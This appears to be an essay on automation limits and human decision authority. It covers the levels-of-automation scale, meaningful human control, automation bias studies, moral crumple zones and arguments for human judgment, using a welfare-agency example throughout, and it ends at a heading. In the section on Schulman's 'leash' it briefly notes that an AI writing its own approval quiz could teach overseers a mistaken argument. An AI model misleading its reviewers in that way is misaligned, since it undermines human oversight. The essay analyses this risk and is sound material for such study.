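# Limits on automation to keep humans deciding: the case for and against international caps

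## What is being limited: automation, delegation and four kinds of limit

Limits on automation are rules that keep humans doing tasks or making decisions that machines could take over. Some writers want these rules for particular decisions, such as criminal sentencing. Others want to limit how much a whole society automates, and several of them conclude that the limit must be international, because a country or firm that holds back may lose to one that does not.

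A person can hold either view without the other. Someone who insists on human judges may not mind machines running every factory and bank, while someone who fears a society that no longer needs people may accept machine judges, provided that people still do and decide enough elsewhere.

The worry dates from the first learning machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, challenged the assumption that people can always interrupt a machine they have built (Wiener, 1960). He argued that a machine may act faster than its owners can understand what it is doing, so their criticism comes too late to matter. For example, the owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output might go bankrupt on unsold bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. A machine that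 learned to fight from war games might win on points at the cost of national survival. Wiener warned about the loss of control but did not list decisions that should be withheld from machines.

Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, came closer to a prohibition in a 1976 book. The New Republic's *Does It Hold Up?* quotes him as arguing that nobody should give computers tasks that demand wisdom, since nobody yet had a way to make them wise. Just Tech's *Computer Power and Human Reason* summarizes the book with a stronger version, in which computers will always lack compassion and wisdom and so should never make important decisions. The first objection would no longer apply if computers became wise, while the stronger one needs an argument that they will always lack these qualities.

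By late 2026 machines can take over much longer pieces of work than they could a year earlier. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gives AI agents (programs that work through many steps without a person directing each one) tasks that people have also done, and measures each task's length by how long people took. The model behind the original ChatGPT managed tasks of about 30 seconds. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, managed tasks of about 12 hours, although *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) notes that METR's margin of error ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that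 this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Models do worse where success can't be checked automatically. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Use of AI at work is also spreading, but it is still low. In August 2026, 16% of US employees told the polling firm Gallup that they used AI every day, according to Exame's *Quanto do seu dia já passa por IA?* (2026), up from 12% the previous autumn, according to The Independent's *Americans are embracing AI in the workplace at remarkable speed*. Exame also cites a Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis estimate that generative AI played a part in 5.3% of US working hours in August, down from 6.3% in the second quarter. Nairametrics' *AI use at work remains below 10% despite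 global adoption surge* (2026) describes an international survey by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, which found that fewer than one person in ten uses AI daily for work. All these surveys measure people's use of AI tools, so they leave out programs that run without a user, such as one that processes forms overnight.

### Automation, augmentation and decision authority

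Automation means having a machine do a task or make a decision in place of a person. Augmentation means using a machine to help a person who still does the task or makes the decision. Bhorat (2023) reports that one witness at US congressional hearings on automation in 1955 declined to define it because the committee had already heard as many definitions as witnesses. Bhorat's paper, *Automation Anxiety And a Right to Freedom from Automated Systems and AI*, counts both the substitution and the augmentation of human work as automation. This definition suits a history of people's unease about machines, but it is too broad for a legal limit, because a cap on automation in this sense would also restrict tools that leave every decision with a person.

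A second difficulty is that the meaning of "automation" drifts. The US National Academies define automation as a device or system that accomplishes, wholly or partly, a function that a human operator used to carry out. They observe that once a machine has completely taken over a function, people eventually see it as an ordinary machine operation. A law that followed common usage would therefore stop covering the most complete cases first. The definition also leaves out functions that no human ever performed, such as ranking millions of web pages in a fraction of a second, and anyone who wants to limit the total amount of automation must decide whether those count.

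To handle a claim for housing benefit, for example, a welfare agency has to collect documents, work out the household's income, decide whether the claimant qualifies, and then pay or refuse. Suppose the agency buys software that reads the documents and does the sums, while a caseworker settles each claim. The agency has automated most of the work, but the caseworker keeps decision authority, meaning the recognised power to settle what will be done, including the power to refuse or reverse a recommendation.

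The opposite arrangement is just as possible. Caseworkers interview claimants, type in their answers and post the letters, but a software score determines who gets the money. A count of jobs would make this agency look barely automated because people do nearly all the tasks, yet none of them can change the outcome.

Someone with decision authority delegates by letting another person, or a machine, decide within certain bounds while keeping the right to take the decision back. The agency's director already delegates to caseworkers, and delegating to software takes the same form. Whether the director can still take the decision back is a practical question. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, hold that human choices must actually shape the final result, so a doctor who disputes a diagnosis has authority only on paper if the system cannot accept the correction. The equivalent test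 at the agency is whether a caseworker's objection stops the letter from being sent.

A person may also formally have the final say but no real chance to use it. A caseworker who must sign off 400 claims in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. That is likely to produce nominal approval, a human sign-off that changes nothing because the person lacks the time, knowledge or power to decide otherwise. The Straits Times column *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* adds that people tend to trust machines even after a warning not to, so more time alone may not fix this.

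### Levels of automation

Many arrangements fall between a caseworker working alone and software working alone. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) aims to give engineers an objective basis for choosing which functions to automate and to what extent. Its model combines four types of function (gathering information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out) with a ten-step scale of how much the machine does. The table's middle column follows the wording of *Automation* (2003), a chapter of a US Federal Aviation Administration design standard, but reverses the order so that automation increases down the page.

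| Level | What the system does | At the welfare agency |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no assistance | A caseworker reads the file and settles the claim |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of alternatives | Software lists every outcome the rules allow |
| 3 | Narrows the selection to a few | Software leaves only the outcomes that fit the claimant's income |
| 4 | Suggests one alternative | Software recommends refusal |
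| 5 | Acts if the user approves | Software sends the refusal once a caseworker agrees |
| 6 | Allows a limited time to veto, then acts | The refusal goes out on Friday unless a caseworker stops it |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the user | A caseworker receives notice of each refusal |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the user only on request | A caseworker who looks up the claim can see the refusal |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the user only if the system finds it necessary | A caseworker hears of the refusals that the software flags |
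| 10 | Acts with no human involvement | No caseworker has any part in the claim |

The step from level 5 to level 6 looks small on paper but matters in practice, because if a caseworker does nothing, a refusal is held up at level 5 but goes through at level 6. When the agency is short of staff, level 5 therefore produces a backlog, while level 6 produces machine decisions. From level 7 upwards, a person can only undo what the software has already done, and from level 8 they may not know that there is anything to undo.

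A designer can also choose different levels for different functions. The agency could gather and analyse documents at level 10 but stop at level 4 for the decision. The FAA standard similarly recommends that automation go no further than suggesting a preferred option for tasks with greater uncertainty and risk. Liu and Xu also sort tasks by risk. They would let AI decide routine matters such as data entry, let it propose under human supervision in moderate-risk work such as content moderation, and confine it to a supporting role in surgery or weapons.

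Much of this engineering advice is based on performance. Another rule in the FAA standard is to automate only the functions that machines perform well and to leave people the functions that they perform better. Under such a rule, people keep fewer functions as machines improve. Anyone who thinks that humans should decide even where a machine would decide better needs a reason other than performance.

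### Four kinds of limit

The scale describes one function in one organisation. Lawmakers who want to limit automation have to choose what their rule will apply to, and that choice greatly affects the agency.

One kind of limit is the reserved decision, which a rule requires a human to make. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which Bhorat cites among the signs of growing worry about dependence on automation, contains a similar limit, the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing. Suppose the law reserves every refusal of housing benefit. The agency may not then run refusals at level 6 or above, but it may still automate the paperwork and the approvals. It may also let software choose which claimants to investigate for fraud, and a claimant who waits six months for the result goes without money even though nobody has refused the claim.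 The effect of the limit therefore depends as much on how lawmakers define the decision as on the requirement that a human make it.

An overall cap limits how far a whole economy or society may be automated, across all domains. Its supporters mainly worry about gradual disempowerment, the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and states as each stops needing human participation. Leaving aside how to measure it, suppose a country lets machines make at most half of all decisions. While the national total stays under half, the agency may use machines to refuse every claim. Once the total reaches half, the agency may not automate even a change of address until some other body hands work back to people. The cap therefore doesn't protect any particular claimant, and if it weighs all decisions alike, a country could comply by leaving people the trivial ones.

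An input cap is a government limit on what automation needs, such as computing power or model capability. Under such a cap, the agency might have to do without the most capable AI models. This could change very little for housing benefit, because the rules are largely arithmetic and a simple program of a kind that has existed for decades can apply them and send out refusals. The same cap might prevent augmentation by depriving caseworkers of a powerful assistant for reading medical letters in a foreign language. An input cap does restrict the automation of work that only advanced models can do, and officials may find computer chips easier to count than decisions.

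A pace limit slows automation or AI development without fixing a final level. If the agency may move no more than a tenth of its caseload to software each year, it can still automate everything within ten years. But appeal tribunals can discover errors while most claimants still deal with a person, and the agency keeps staff who know how to decide a claim if it has to return to human decisions. This kind of limit does not address Wiener's concern about speed, because the software still decides each claim moved to it faster than anyone could follow.

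Governments could also impose an automation tax, a charge on each automated task. The tax is meant to make the automating firm bear the costs it imposes on others. Economists call such costs externalities, a term for any cost or benefit of an action that falls on others and that the person acting therefore does not take into account. If a decision costs the agency €40 with a caseworker and €1 with software, automating it is still cheaper under any tax below €39. The tax does not prohibit any automation, and the government learns only afterwards how much it has allowed.

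Foreign competition affects some of these rules more than others. A country that lets only human caseworkers refuse housing claims mainly faces higher wage bills and longer waits, because claimants cannot apply to a faster agency abroad. A country that caps automation across its whole economy also holds back its exporters, laboratories and army, which all have rivals in countries without a cap.

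## When a human decision is meaningful and when it is only a signature

When a law requires a human decision, an official can comply by signing whatever a machine recommends. People who want more than a signature usually ask for "meaningful human control". Liu and Xu trace the phrase to a 2013 report on British weapons by the campaign group Article 36. Within a year, the phrase had become a central theme of United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. Governments broadly support the idea but have not agreed on a definition.

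### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposes two necessary conditions for such control. It starts from a theory by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that people are responsible for an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone with a severe fear of open spaces may see every reason to go out and help an injured stranger but be unable to move, because the process behind their behavior doesn't respond to those reasons. The paper extends this theory to processes that run partly through machines.

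Their tracking condition requires a system to respond to people's relevant moral reasons and the facts those reasons depend on, so that if either had been different, the system's behavior would have changed appropriately. One of their examples is an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies by detecting snow in the background. It classified its test photographs correctly but would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. Benefit software that refuses every late claim could similarly look accurate for years, until a claimant is late because of a hospital stay, which the law accepts as an excuse.

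Under the tracing condition, at least one person who designs or uses the system must be able to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. This person need not be at the controls when something goes wrong, just as a drunk driver's responsibility for a crash goes back to the decision to drink. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine a weapon whose programmers know its limits but expect commanders to answer for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody in this case meets both requirements, which leaves a responsibility gap.

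On this account, someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on is present but not in control. A system can also be under meaningful control even if nobody approves its individual actions. A fully automated welfare agency could qualify if its software tracked the reasons written into the law and its director understood the software and answered for it. Requiring a human to decide each refusal therefore goes beyond meaningful control as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven define it. Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future* comes closer to that requirement, since it would keep humans centrally involved and would not delegate important decisions to AI. Where a system does act autonomously, its makers would have to state the probability of a failure and justify their estimate.

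### What one approval requires

These accounts are about whole systems. A single approval is more than a signature only if the person giving it has enough time, understands both the case and the machine, has an alternative to choose, and has the power to refuse. An official who approves 300 machine recommendations in an eight-hour day has at most 96 seconds for each, on average.

An official who takes no breaks has 96 seconds for each file. That is enough to compare the income on a form with the income on a payslip, but not to read a ten-page medical report. The official could hurry through the easy files to save time for the hard ones, but only if they can tell which files are hard before reading them.

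More time would not help an official if the screen showed only a score and the word "refuse". The official has to know which facts the recommendation rests on and where the software tends to go wrong. They also need to be able to choose a different outcome. If the only other button sends the file back through the same software, the official can delay the software's decision but cannot make a different one.

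An official's power to refuse depends partly on how long refusing takes, and an official with a daily target will learn to agree if disagreeing is slow. Suppose an official has 300 files to review in an eight-hour day, and every disagreement requires a written justification that takes 15 minutes. Ten disagreements use up two and a half hours and leave 68 seconds for each of the other 290 files.

An agency can't easily tell from the approval rate whether any of these requirements is met. If the software is right 99 times in 100, a careful official approves about 297 of 300 files and a careless one approves all of them. The agency would learn more by slipping in a few files with known errors and counting how many the official stops.

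### Schulman's leash

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, suggested in 2023 that the AI system itself should make sure that human approval is meaningful. In the talk *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, he expected AI to outperform people at basically all jobs, which would create strong incentives to let it run companies and perhaps governments. He proposed a "leash" that the system enforces on itself. Before any consequential action, it must ask a human for approval, and the human must understand the reasons for the action and its costs and benefits. The system might first have to teach the person the background and then quiz them. Schulman's examples of consequential actions were a transaction above a certain value and anything that significantly affects a person, such as firing them.

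This is level 5 on the ten-level scale of automation, where the computer acts only if a human approves, with an added exam. A shortage of human time should therefore delay decisions rather than lead people to approve them without real review.

However, the system that requests approval also writes the lesson and the exam, so a person could get full marks by learning a mistaken argument. The system also has to identify which of its actions are consequential, which is difficult when many small steps add up to a large one.

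Schulman did not estimate how long this would take. If each lesson and quiz took ten minutes, 300 recommendations a day would need 50 hours of human attention, more than six officials can give. The agency might instead treat only the refusals as consequential. With 30 refusals a day, the lessons and quizzes would take one official five hours and leave 40 seconds for each of the other 270 files.

Schulman called requiring human approval deeply flawed and expected a lot of pressure to drop it because it slows things down. The more serious worry in the talk was that regulators would extend it to work that AI ought to be allowed to do. Schulman compared this to the New York subway, which still has conductors because their union lobbied for them. A modest version is still useful, because an assistant that asks before it spends money or hands over a password protects its user from fraud.

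### What people do with machine advice

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own checks. It can lead people to do something wrong because the machine recommended it, or to miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm. The Straits Times column describes an experiment at Volvo Cars in which almost 30% of participants let a semi-autonomous car drive into an object on the road.

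In 2022 Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms and concluded from the evidence that people cannot do the job these policies give them. Green also argued that the policies make faulty algorithms look legitimate. The review came before most officials had used a chatbot, but newer experiments with chatbots support the same conclusion.

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,372 people in total. Participants answered seven problems in which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. Many could consult a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, but nobody had to use it or follow its answers. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer on some problems and the tempting wrong answer on others, each with a short explanation.

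In the first experiment, people without the chatbot got 45.8% of the problems right. Those with access to it got 71.0% right when its answer was correct and 31.5% when its answer was wrong, so wrong answers left them worse off than having no chatbot. Access also raised their confidence by about 12 percentage points, although roughly half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt the chatbot's answer with little scrutiny and treat it as their own judgment.

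The later experiments tested whether time or motivation made a difference. The table counts only the problems on which participants consulted the chatbot.

| Experiment and condition | Followed correct advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| First: no time limit | 92.7% | 79.8% |
| Second: no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% |
| Second: 30 seconds per problem | 67.4% | 72.3% |
| Third: no reward or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% |
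| Third: reward and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% |

People with unlimited time followed wrong advice about as often as people with 30 seconds, which suggests that giving officials longer may not fix nominal approval. Combining payment for correct answers with immediate feedback roughly doubled the rate at which people rejected wrong advice, though they still followed it more often than not. Few officials get feedback like that. An official who wrongly refuses a housing claim may not hear about it until after an appeal a year later, if at all.

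If the official with 300 files behaved like the participants in the first experiment, and the software was wrong in six cases a day, the official would stop about one of the six errors and overturn about 21 correct recommendations. This is only an illustration, since the participants were solving puzzles and saw wrong answers far more often than the official would. Still, it shows that when errors are rare, even a diligent reviewer with a small tendency to overrule correct recommendations can add more errors than they catch.

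Research on human-AI teams has found this kind of loss more generally. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Humans with AI did better than humans alone (Hedges' *g* = 0.64) but worse than either humans or AI alone, whichever did better (*g* = −0.23). Hedges' *g* is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. The loss appeared in tasks where people chose between set options, as an approving official does.

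Whether people and AI did better together depended largely on which was better alone. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people using the AI 69%. In the same set-up with pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and people using the AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule the machine. In more than 95% of the systems they studied, a human made the final decision.

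Those experiments mostly used older kinds of AI, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the overall loss disappeared when the analysis covered only studies from 2022 and 2023. The loss has since reappeared in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which used AI agents to find and analyse experiments with generative AI. The results, reported in October, cover 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (*g* = −0.35). The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experimenters also tested the AI alone. The agents may also have made mistakes, since humans checked only 30 papers at each stage.

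All this counts against human approval as a way of catching errors. It doesn't undermine other reasons for wanting humans to decide, but anyone who holds them should expect less accurate decisions wherever the machine is better.

### Who takes the blame

An approval also records who gave it. In a highly automated system, Madeleine Clare Elish wrote in 2019, the human may become a component that "bears the brunt of the moral and legal responsibilities when the overall system malfunctions". Elish called this a "moral crumple zone". The human takes the blame and so protects the system and whoever built it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

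The official with 300 files could easily become one. If a wrongful refusal leaves a family homeless, an inquiry will find the official's signature and a rule giving the official the final say. It may not ask how anyone could have found the mistake in 96 seconds. The official expects to be held responsible but does not understand the software, and the developers who do understand it do not expect to take the blame. The tracing condition therefore fails, even though a person signs every decision.

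A rule that requires only a human in the loop can thus fail even when everyone obeys it. The official has signed, but the software has in effect settled all 300 claims. Such a rule can even do harm by giving the agency an excuse. *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age?* (Khan, 2026) describes US bills under which any human review, even a cursory look at a healthcare document, frees a business from having to disclose that it used AI. Other bills try to protect the reviewer, such as one in California that would shield healthcare workers from liability when an AI system causes harm.

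### A case where it worked

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,915 women to this double reading or to a procedure that used AI. In the AI group, software scored each scan from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also supported the radiologists as they read.

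*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that radiologists detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, compared with 5.0 with standard reading. False positives did not rise significantly, and the radiologists had 44% less reading to do. The final results, published by Gommers and colleagues in January 2026, also count cancers found between screenings. With these included, radiologists with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without it. According to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, both groups correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer. Cancers between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but that difference could be due to chance.

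The radiologists were specialists in the task and could form their own opinion from the scan, whereas the official may see little beyond the recommendation. The software also reduced the number of readings and directed the second reader to the scans where a second opinion was most likely to matter. Reading images may also be an especially favourable case, since *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, finds the strongest evidence of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy.

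The result is still compatible with the findings on human-AI teams. MASAI compared radiologists using AI with radiologists working without it, and it shows that AI can improve human decisions. Because it did not test AI alone, it does not show that radiologists improve on the AI's decisions. Another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, did test AI alone and found that it detected about as many cancers as two radiologists (a ratio of 0.98, with a margin of error from 0.93 to 1.04).

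Radiologists made every diagnosis in the trial, but the software decided whether one or two of them would read each scan. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of one such model on past scans. The older version gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, and the newer one to 93.5%. Under the MASAI rule, the older version would have sent about one in eight of those cancers to a single reader.

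### Better design and faster machines

Better design can help keep human decisions meaningful. In ScreenTrustCAD, the radiologists did not see the AI's result when making their own reading, so they could not simply adopt it. A Californian bill that Khan describes would similarly require human reviewers to gather their own evidence about a worker in firing and promotion decisions. In the 2026 meta-analysis, teams did better when the human and the AI handled different parts of a task, although this may reflect other features of those experiments. Airlines teach pilots how automation fails and encourage them to fly by hand now and then, which The Straits Times column counts among the lessons of past disasters.

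Nearly all of these measures take human time, and people are not speeding up to match the machines. An agency needs as many officials as its daily decisions multiplied by the minutes each one deserves, divided by the 480 minutes in a working day. At ten minutes each, 300 decisions take between six and seven officials. If cheaper software lets the agency handle 3,000, it needs more than 60. A single official would have less than ten seconds per file. The Straits Times column describes the same pressure in war, where AI has cut the time between finding a target and striking it from hours to minutes or even seconds. AI agents add another problem, because a single approval may now cover work that would have taken a person a week.

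AI can also save the reviewer time, for example by summarising each file or by picking out the 48 that most need a ten-minute review. But an official who reads summaries relies on a second system to check the first, and software that picks the 48 in practice decides the other 252 cases.

The problem also gets worse as AI becomes more capable. In the 2024 meta-analysis, human-AI teams did better than the stronger of the two working alone when that was the human (*g* = 0.46), and worse when it was the AI (*g* = −0.54). As AI improves, it will be the stronger of the two on more tasks. People may also get worse at the task. Shaw and Nave cite research on doctors who used AI during endoscopy, which found that repeatedly deferring to its recommendations can erode their performance without it.

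So design only partly answers the objection. It can keep people in control of the system as a whole, since they can set the rules, test samples and switch the software off, and this work does not grow in proportion to the number of cases. That may be enough for tracking and tracing. But design does not keep a human deciding each case once cases arrive faster than anyone can read them. A law that reserves benefit refusals for humans would also have to limit how many refusals one person may sign in a day. At ten minutes each, the limit would be 48 in an eight-hour day.

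## Why it might matter that humans decide, even when machines decide better

A law that let each official sign at most 48 refusals a day would be expensive. Wherever the software is more accurate than the official, it would also leave more claimants with the wrong answer. Its supporters must therefore think that a human decision has some value apart from its accuracy. Their argument runs as follows:

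1. Some decisions have a value that depends on who makes them, and not only on how they turn out.
2. Machine decisions lack this value.
3. The better outcomes that a machine would bring do not always outweigh the loss of this value.
4. Humans should therefore keep decision authority wherever the loss is greater than the gain.

Even if every premise is true, the argument doesn't justify human authority over everything, because the machine should decide wherever the gain from its better decisions outweighs the value of having a human decide. The argument also assumes that a person really decides, so it doesn't support having people approve the machine's decisions in name only.

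In private life, who does something can matter as well as how well it is done. A letter of condolence means much less if the sender had a chatbot write it, and few people would let a matchmaker pick their spouse just because the matchmaker would choose better. It is less clear whether the same holds for public decisions. Kieffaber (2026) imagines a country founded in 2030 where human legislators write the laws and a language model called Judge.AI applies them. Citizens can ask in advance whether something they plan to do is legal, and the model tells them exactly what it would decide at a trial. Kieffaber argues that textualists, who think judges should simply apply the words of the law, ought to welcome this system but won't.

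They might be reluctant because they value something about human judging besides correct results. But they might also doubt that any model could be so reliable, or want a judge who can soften a badly written law, and both are worries about outcomes. The first premise needs a reason that still holds when the machine's outcomes are at least as good.

### Self-government

One such reason comes from the theory of political legitimacy, which concerns what gives a state the right to coerce people. In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), the philosopher John Danaher holds that legitimacy depends on both outcomes and procedures. If only outcomes mattered, officials could treat witnesses cruelly whenever this made verdicts more accurate, and a respectful process is not enough if it leads to clearly bad decisions.

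Danaher adapts an argument about rule by experts from the political philosopher David Estlund. Estlund argues that giving power to the people who best recognise good political outcomes does not necessarily make a government more legitimate, even if some outcomes are better than others whatever procedure leads to them. People must be able to understand and accept the reasons for the power that others have over them, and an expert's reasons may be beyond them. Danaher applies this objection to "algocracy", his term for a system in which algorithms organise public decision-making. He argues that legitimate procedures must let people take part in public decisions and understand them. Growing reliance on algorithms leaves less room for both, so in his view it threatens legitimacy even where it improves results.

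Danaher gives the example of an Amazon warehouse where software puts each item on whichever shelf has space. This wastes less room than grouping similar goods together, but workers can't find anything unless the software plots their route. They know what the system is for and still depend on it completely. Danaher fears that the same could happen in public administration. If a tax authority lets software choose whom to audit, citizens must be able to examine and challenge the factors it uses, not just know that it picks likely evaders. They need not follow every line of code. Trade secrets, machine learning and the habit of building new programs on top of old ones all make such scrutiny difficult.

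The argument counts against machines only to the extent that they are harder to understand than people. An agency could publish a simple program that applies the rules on housing benefit, and any claimant could check its arithmetic. Human judges can be opaque too, and Huq (2020) argues in *A Right to a Human Decision* that transparency does not meaningfully distinguish them from machines. Danaher would also reject government by the few programmers who understand the system, because that would again be rule by experts. *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* argues that opacity makes a government illegitimate only when it leads to further violations of the public's rights, and that the duties involved may not apply to algorithms in the way they apply to human rulers.

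Danaher's argument supports rules that citizens can understand and help to make. It gives much less support to requiring an official to settle each case.

### Answerability to the people affected

Someone who loses their home may want to put their case to a person who has to listen, give reasons and take the blame for a mistake. Huq retells data scientist Cathy O'Neil's story of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who lost federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. No one found the error until one conscientious person looked into the result.

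Taylor's case shows why people need a way to challenge decisions, but it is still about accuracy. A stronger claim is that a hearing has value even if it changes nothing. Huq doubts this and points to criminal trials, where a lawyer normally speaks for the defendant. In Huq's view, the law there mainly protects the defendant's choice of representative, not personal participation. This reply is incomplete because answerability concerns who listens and replies to the defendant, and a defendant with a lawyer still faces a human judge.

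A chatbot can already explain a refusal at any hour and in as much detail as the claimant wants, although its explanation may not match what produced the decision. It cannot lose its job or feel ashamed, but the agency's director can, so a person may still be accountable for a machine's decision.

*The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) proposes an individual right to contest AI decisions, modelled on due process. If a human has to hear these challenges, the right takes up human time only when someone objects. If the agency's software refuses 30 claims a day and three claimants object, one official could spend up to 160 minutes on each objection. *The Right to a Human Decision* (Adam-Prassl, 2026) considers motives for the existing European right that range from accuracy to dignity. It concludes that the right has failed on all of them and that the law should find other ways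 to foster human agency.

### Judges who could be judged

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, look for a defence of human judgment that better technology cannot undermine. They expect the claim that humans catch machines' errors to "wear thin" as machines improve. They instead defend role-reversibility, the principle that in a democracy the people who make decisions should also be open to their effects. On this view, the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants. A human juror who convicts a careless driver could one day be on trial for careless driving, so the juror judges as an equal and the verdict is part of a community's self-government.

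Here the second premise clearly holds, since software cannot go to prison. It is less obvious why this should matter. One answer is that people who might face a punishment have a reason to keep it bearable. Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) replies in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges* that role-reversibility is a means to further ends, which a system with AI judges may be able to achieve in other ways. For instance, the legislators who set the range of sentences would still be subject to them. But legislators decide about crimes in general and never have to look at the defendant.

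Henderson and Brennan-Marquez's 2023 sequel, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, connects the idea to mercy, which they consider central to a humane legal system and impossible to automate even in principle. This is plausible, because if a programmer shortened the sentences of everyone who met certain conditions, those people would have a claim to the reduction, and it would be one more rule rather than mercy. But a judge who is free to show mercy can also favour defendants who resemble the judge. Danaher cites the legal scholar Tal Zarsky, who argues that automation can protect minorities from such bias and that some of the unease about it may come from people whom human discretion favours. Danaher does not fully endorse this, because programmers can build their own biases into the software.

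The most direct argument for reserving particular decisions for humans is role-reversibility, the idea that whoever judges a person should be someone who could be judged in the same way. But it applies to few decisions. It fits juries better than career judges, since a wealthy judge is unlikely ever to stand trial for stealing food. It fits punishment much better than diagnosis, because whether a shadow on a scan is a tumour doesn't depend on whether the radiologist could also get cancer.

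### Practice in deciding

People also learn to make decisions through practice. Bhorat worries that automation will leave less room for practical judgment, the ability to weigh the particulars of a situation and see what it calls for. He extends this concern to professional skills, citing research on pilots who have trouble with mental tasks that the cockpit's equipment normally does for them.

Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, imagines an AI that is far smarter than people and acts in their best interests. Anyone who makes their own choices gets worse results, so people stop choosing and gradually lose the ability. Krook compares this to a conservatorship, in which a court appoints a guardian to make decisions for someone it considers incapable. The comparison is useful because it shows what people could lose even if the AI works as intended. Krook's evidence for the loss of skill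 is weaker. One study Krook cites found more procrastination, more memory loss and poorer academic results among students who gave their work to ChatGPT, but students with heavy workloads were also more likely to use it, which may explain part of the difference.

Fairness is also a problem, because the person who decides gets the practice while someone else may be harmed by a worse decision. A claimant who wrongly loses housing benefit gains nothing from the caseworker's moral development. The agency could also train caseworkers on old files, as airlines train pilots in simulators. The value of practice is therefore a better reason for people to decide about their own lives, and to take part in decisions that citizens make together, than for officials to decide about strangers.

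### Bhorat's right to be free from automation

In the earlier essay *The Right To Be Free From Automation*, Bhorat combines several of these concerns in one right. It should protect people's ability to work, to know and understand where the content they consume comes from, and to make their own decisions. The last of these protections would put people "at the apex of decisions that materially affect them" and give them channels for challenging automated decisions.

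The right is qualified, and Bhorat does not want to dismantle modern technology. It would mean human alternatives and opt-outs, labels on machine-made content, and a duty on firms to try every way of saving jobs and wages before they automate. Bhorat also wants automation treated as a political question rather than left to bargaining between firms and workers, because some workers have much more power than others. In 2016 the South African retailer Pick n Pay tried self-checkout machines and soon dropped them after the country's largest union federation threatened a boycott. Workers without a strong union could not have done this. Bhorat doubts that South Africans lost much, since self-checkout brings new forms of theft and makes customers do more of the work.

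Shany (2023) finds that people have justified new human rights with moral claims, an analysis of the problem and broad political support. Bhorat's proposal is strongest on the moral claims. Its analysis of the problem is weaker, because a cashier who loses a job, a reader who can't tell who wrote an article and a claimant turned down by software have different problems with different remedies. An opt-out could help the claimant, but only if the agency still employs someone who knows how to decide a claim.

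### Being able to correct mistakes

A more practical reason for human authority is that people must be able to notice and reverse a machine's mistakes. This reason doesn't depend on the first premise. Human authority is worth having as insurance even when the machine is usually right.

Takahashi (2026), in *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others*, gives a theoretical reason for involving many people. People notice different things, so one may see a safety risk in a policy where another sees a threat to civil rights. A society that interprets everything in one way can miss errors that another interpretation would reveal. If many agencies used the same software, they could all share its blind spots. Bhorat adds a simpler danger, that a war or an energy crisis could shut the machines down.

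Insurance of this kind does not require a human decision in every case. Huq points out that a political system can place the power to correct mistakes elsewhere, such as in regular audits. Claimants may be an unreliable safeguard, because many never complain. But auditors need to know what a good decision looks like, and they may forget if people stop making decisions themselves. The agency might therefore give its caseworkers a random 5% of claims to decide from scratch. This would keep them in practice and provide a standard for checking the software, at a small fraction of the cost of reserving every refusal for a human.

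### Huq's case against an individual right

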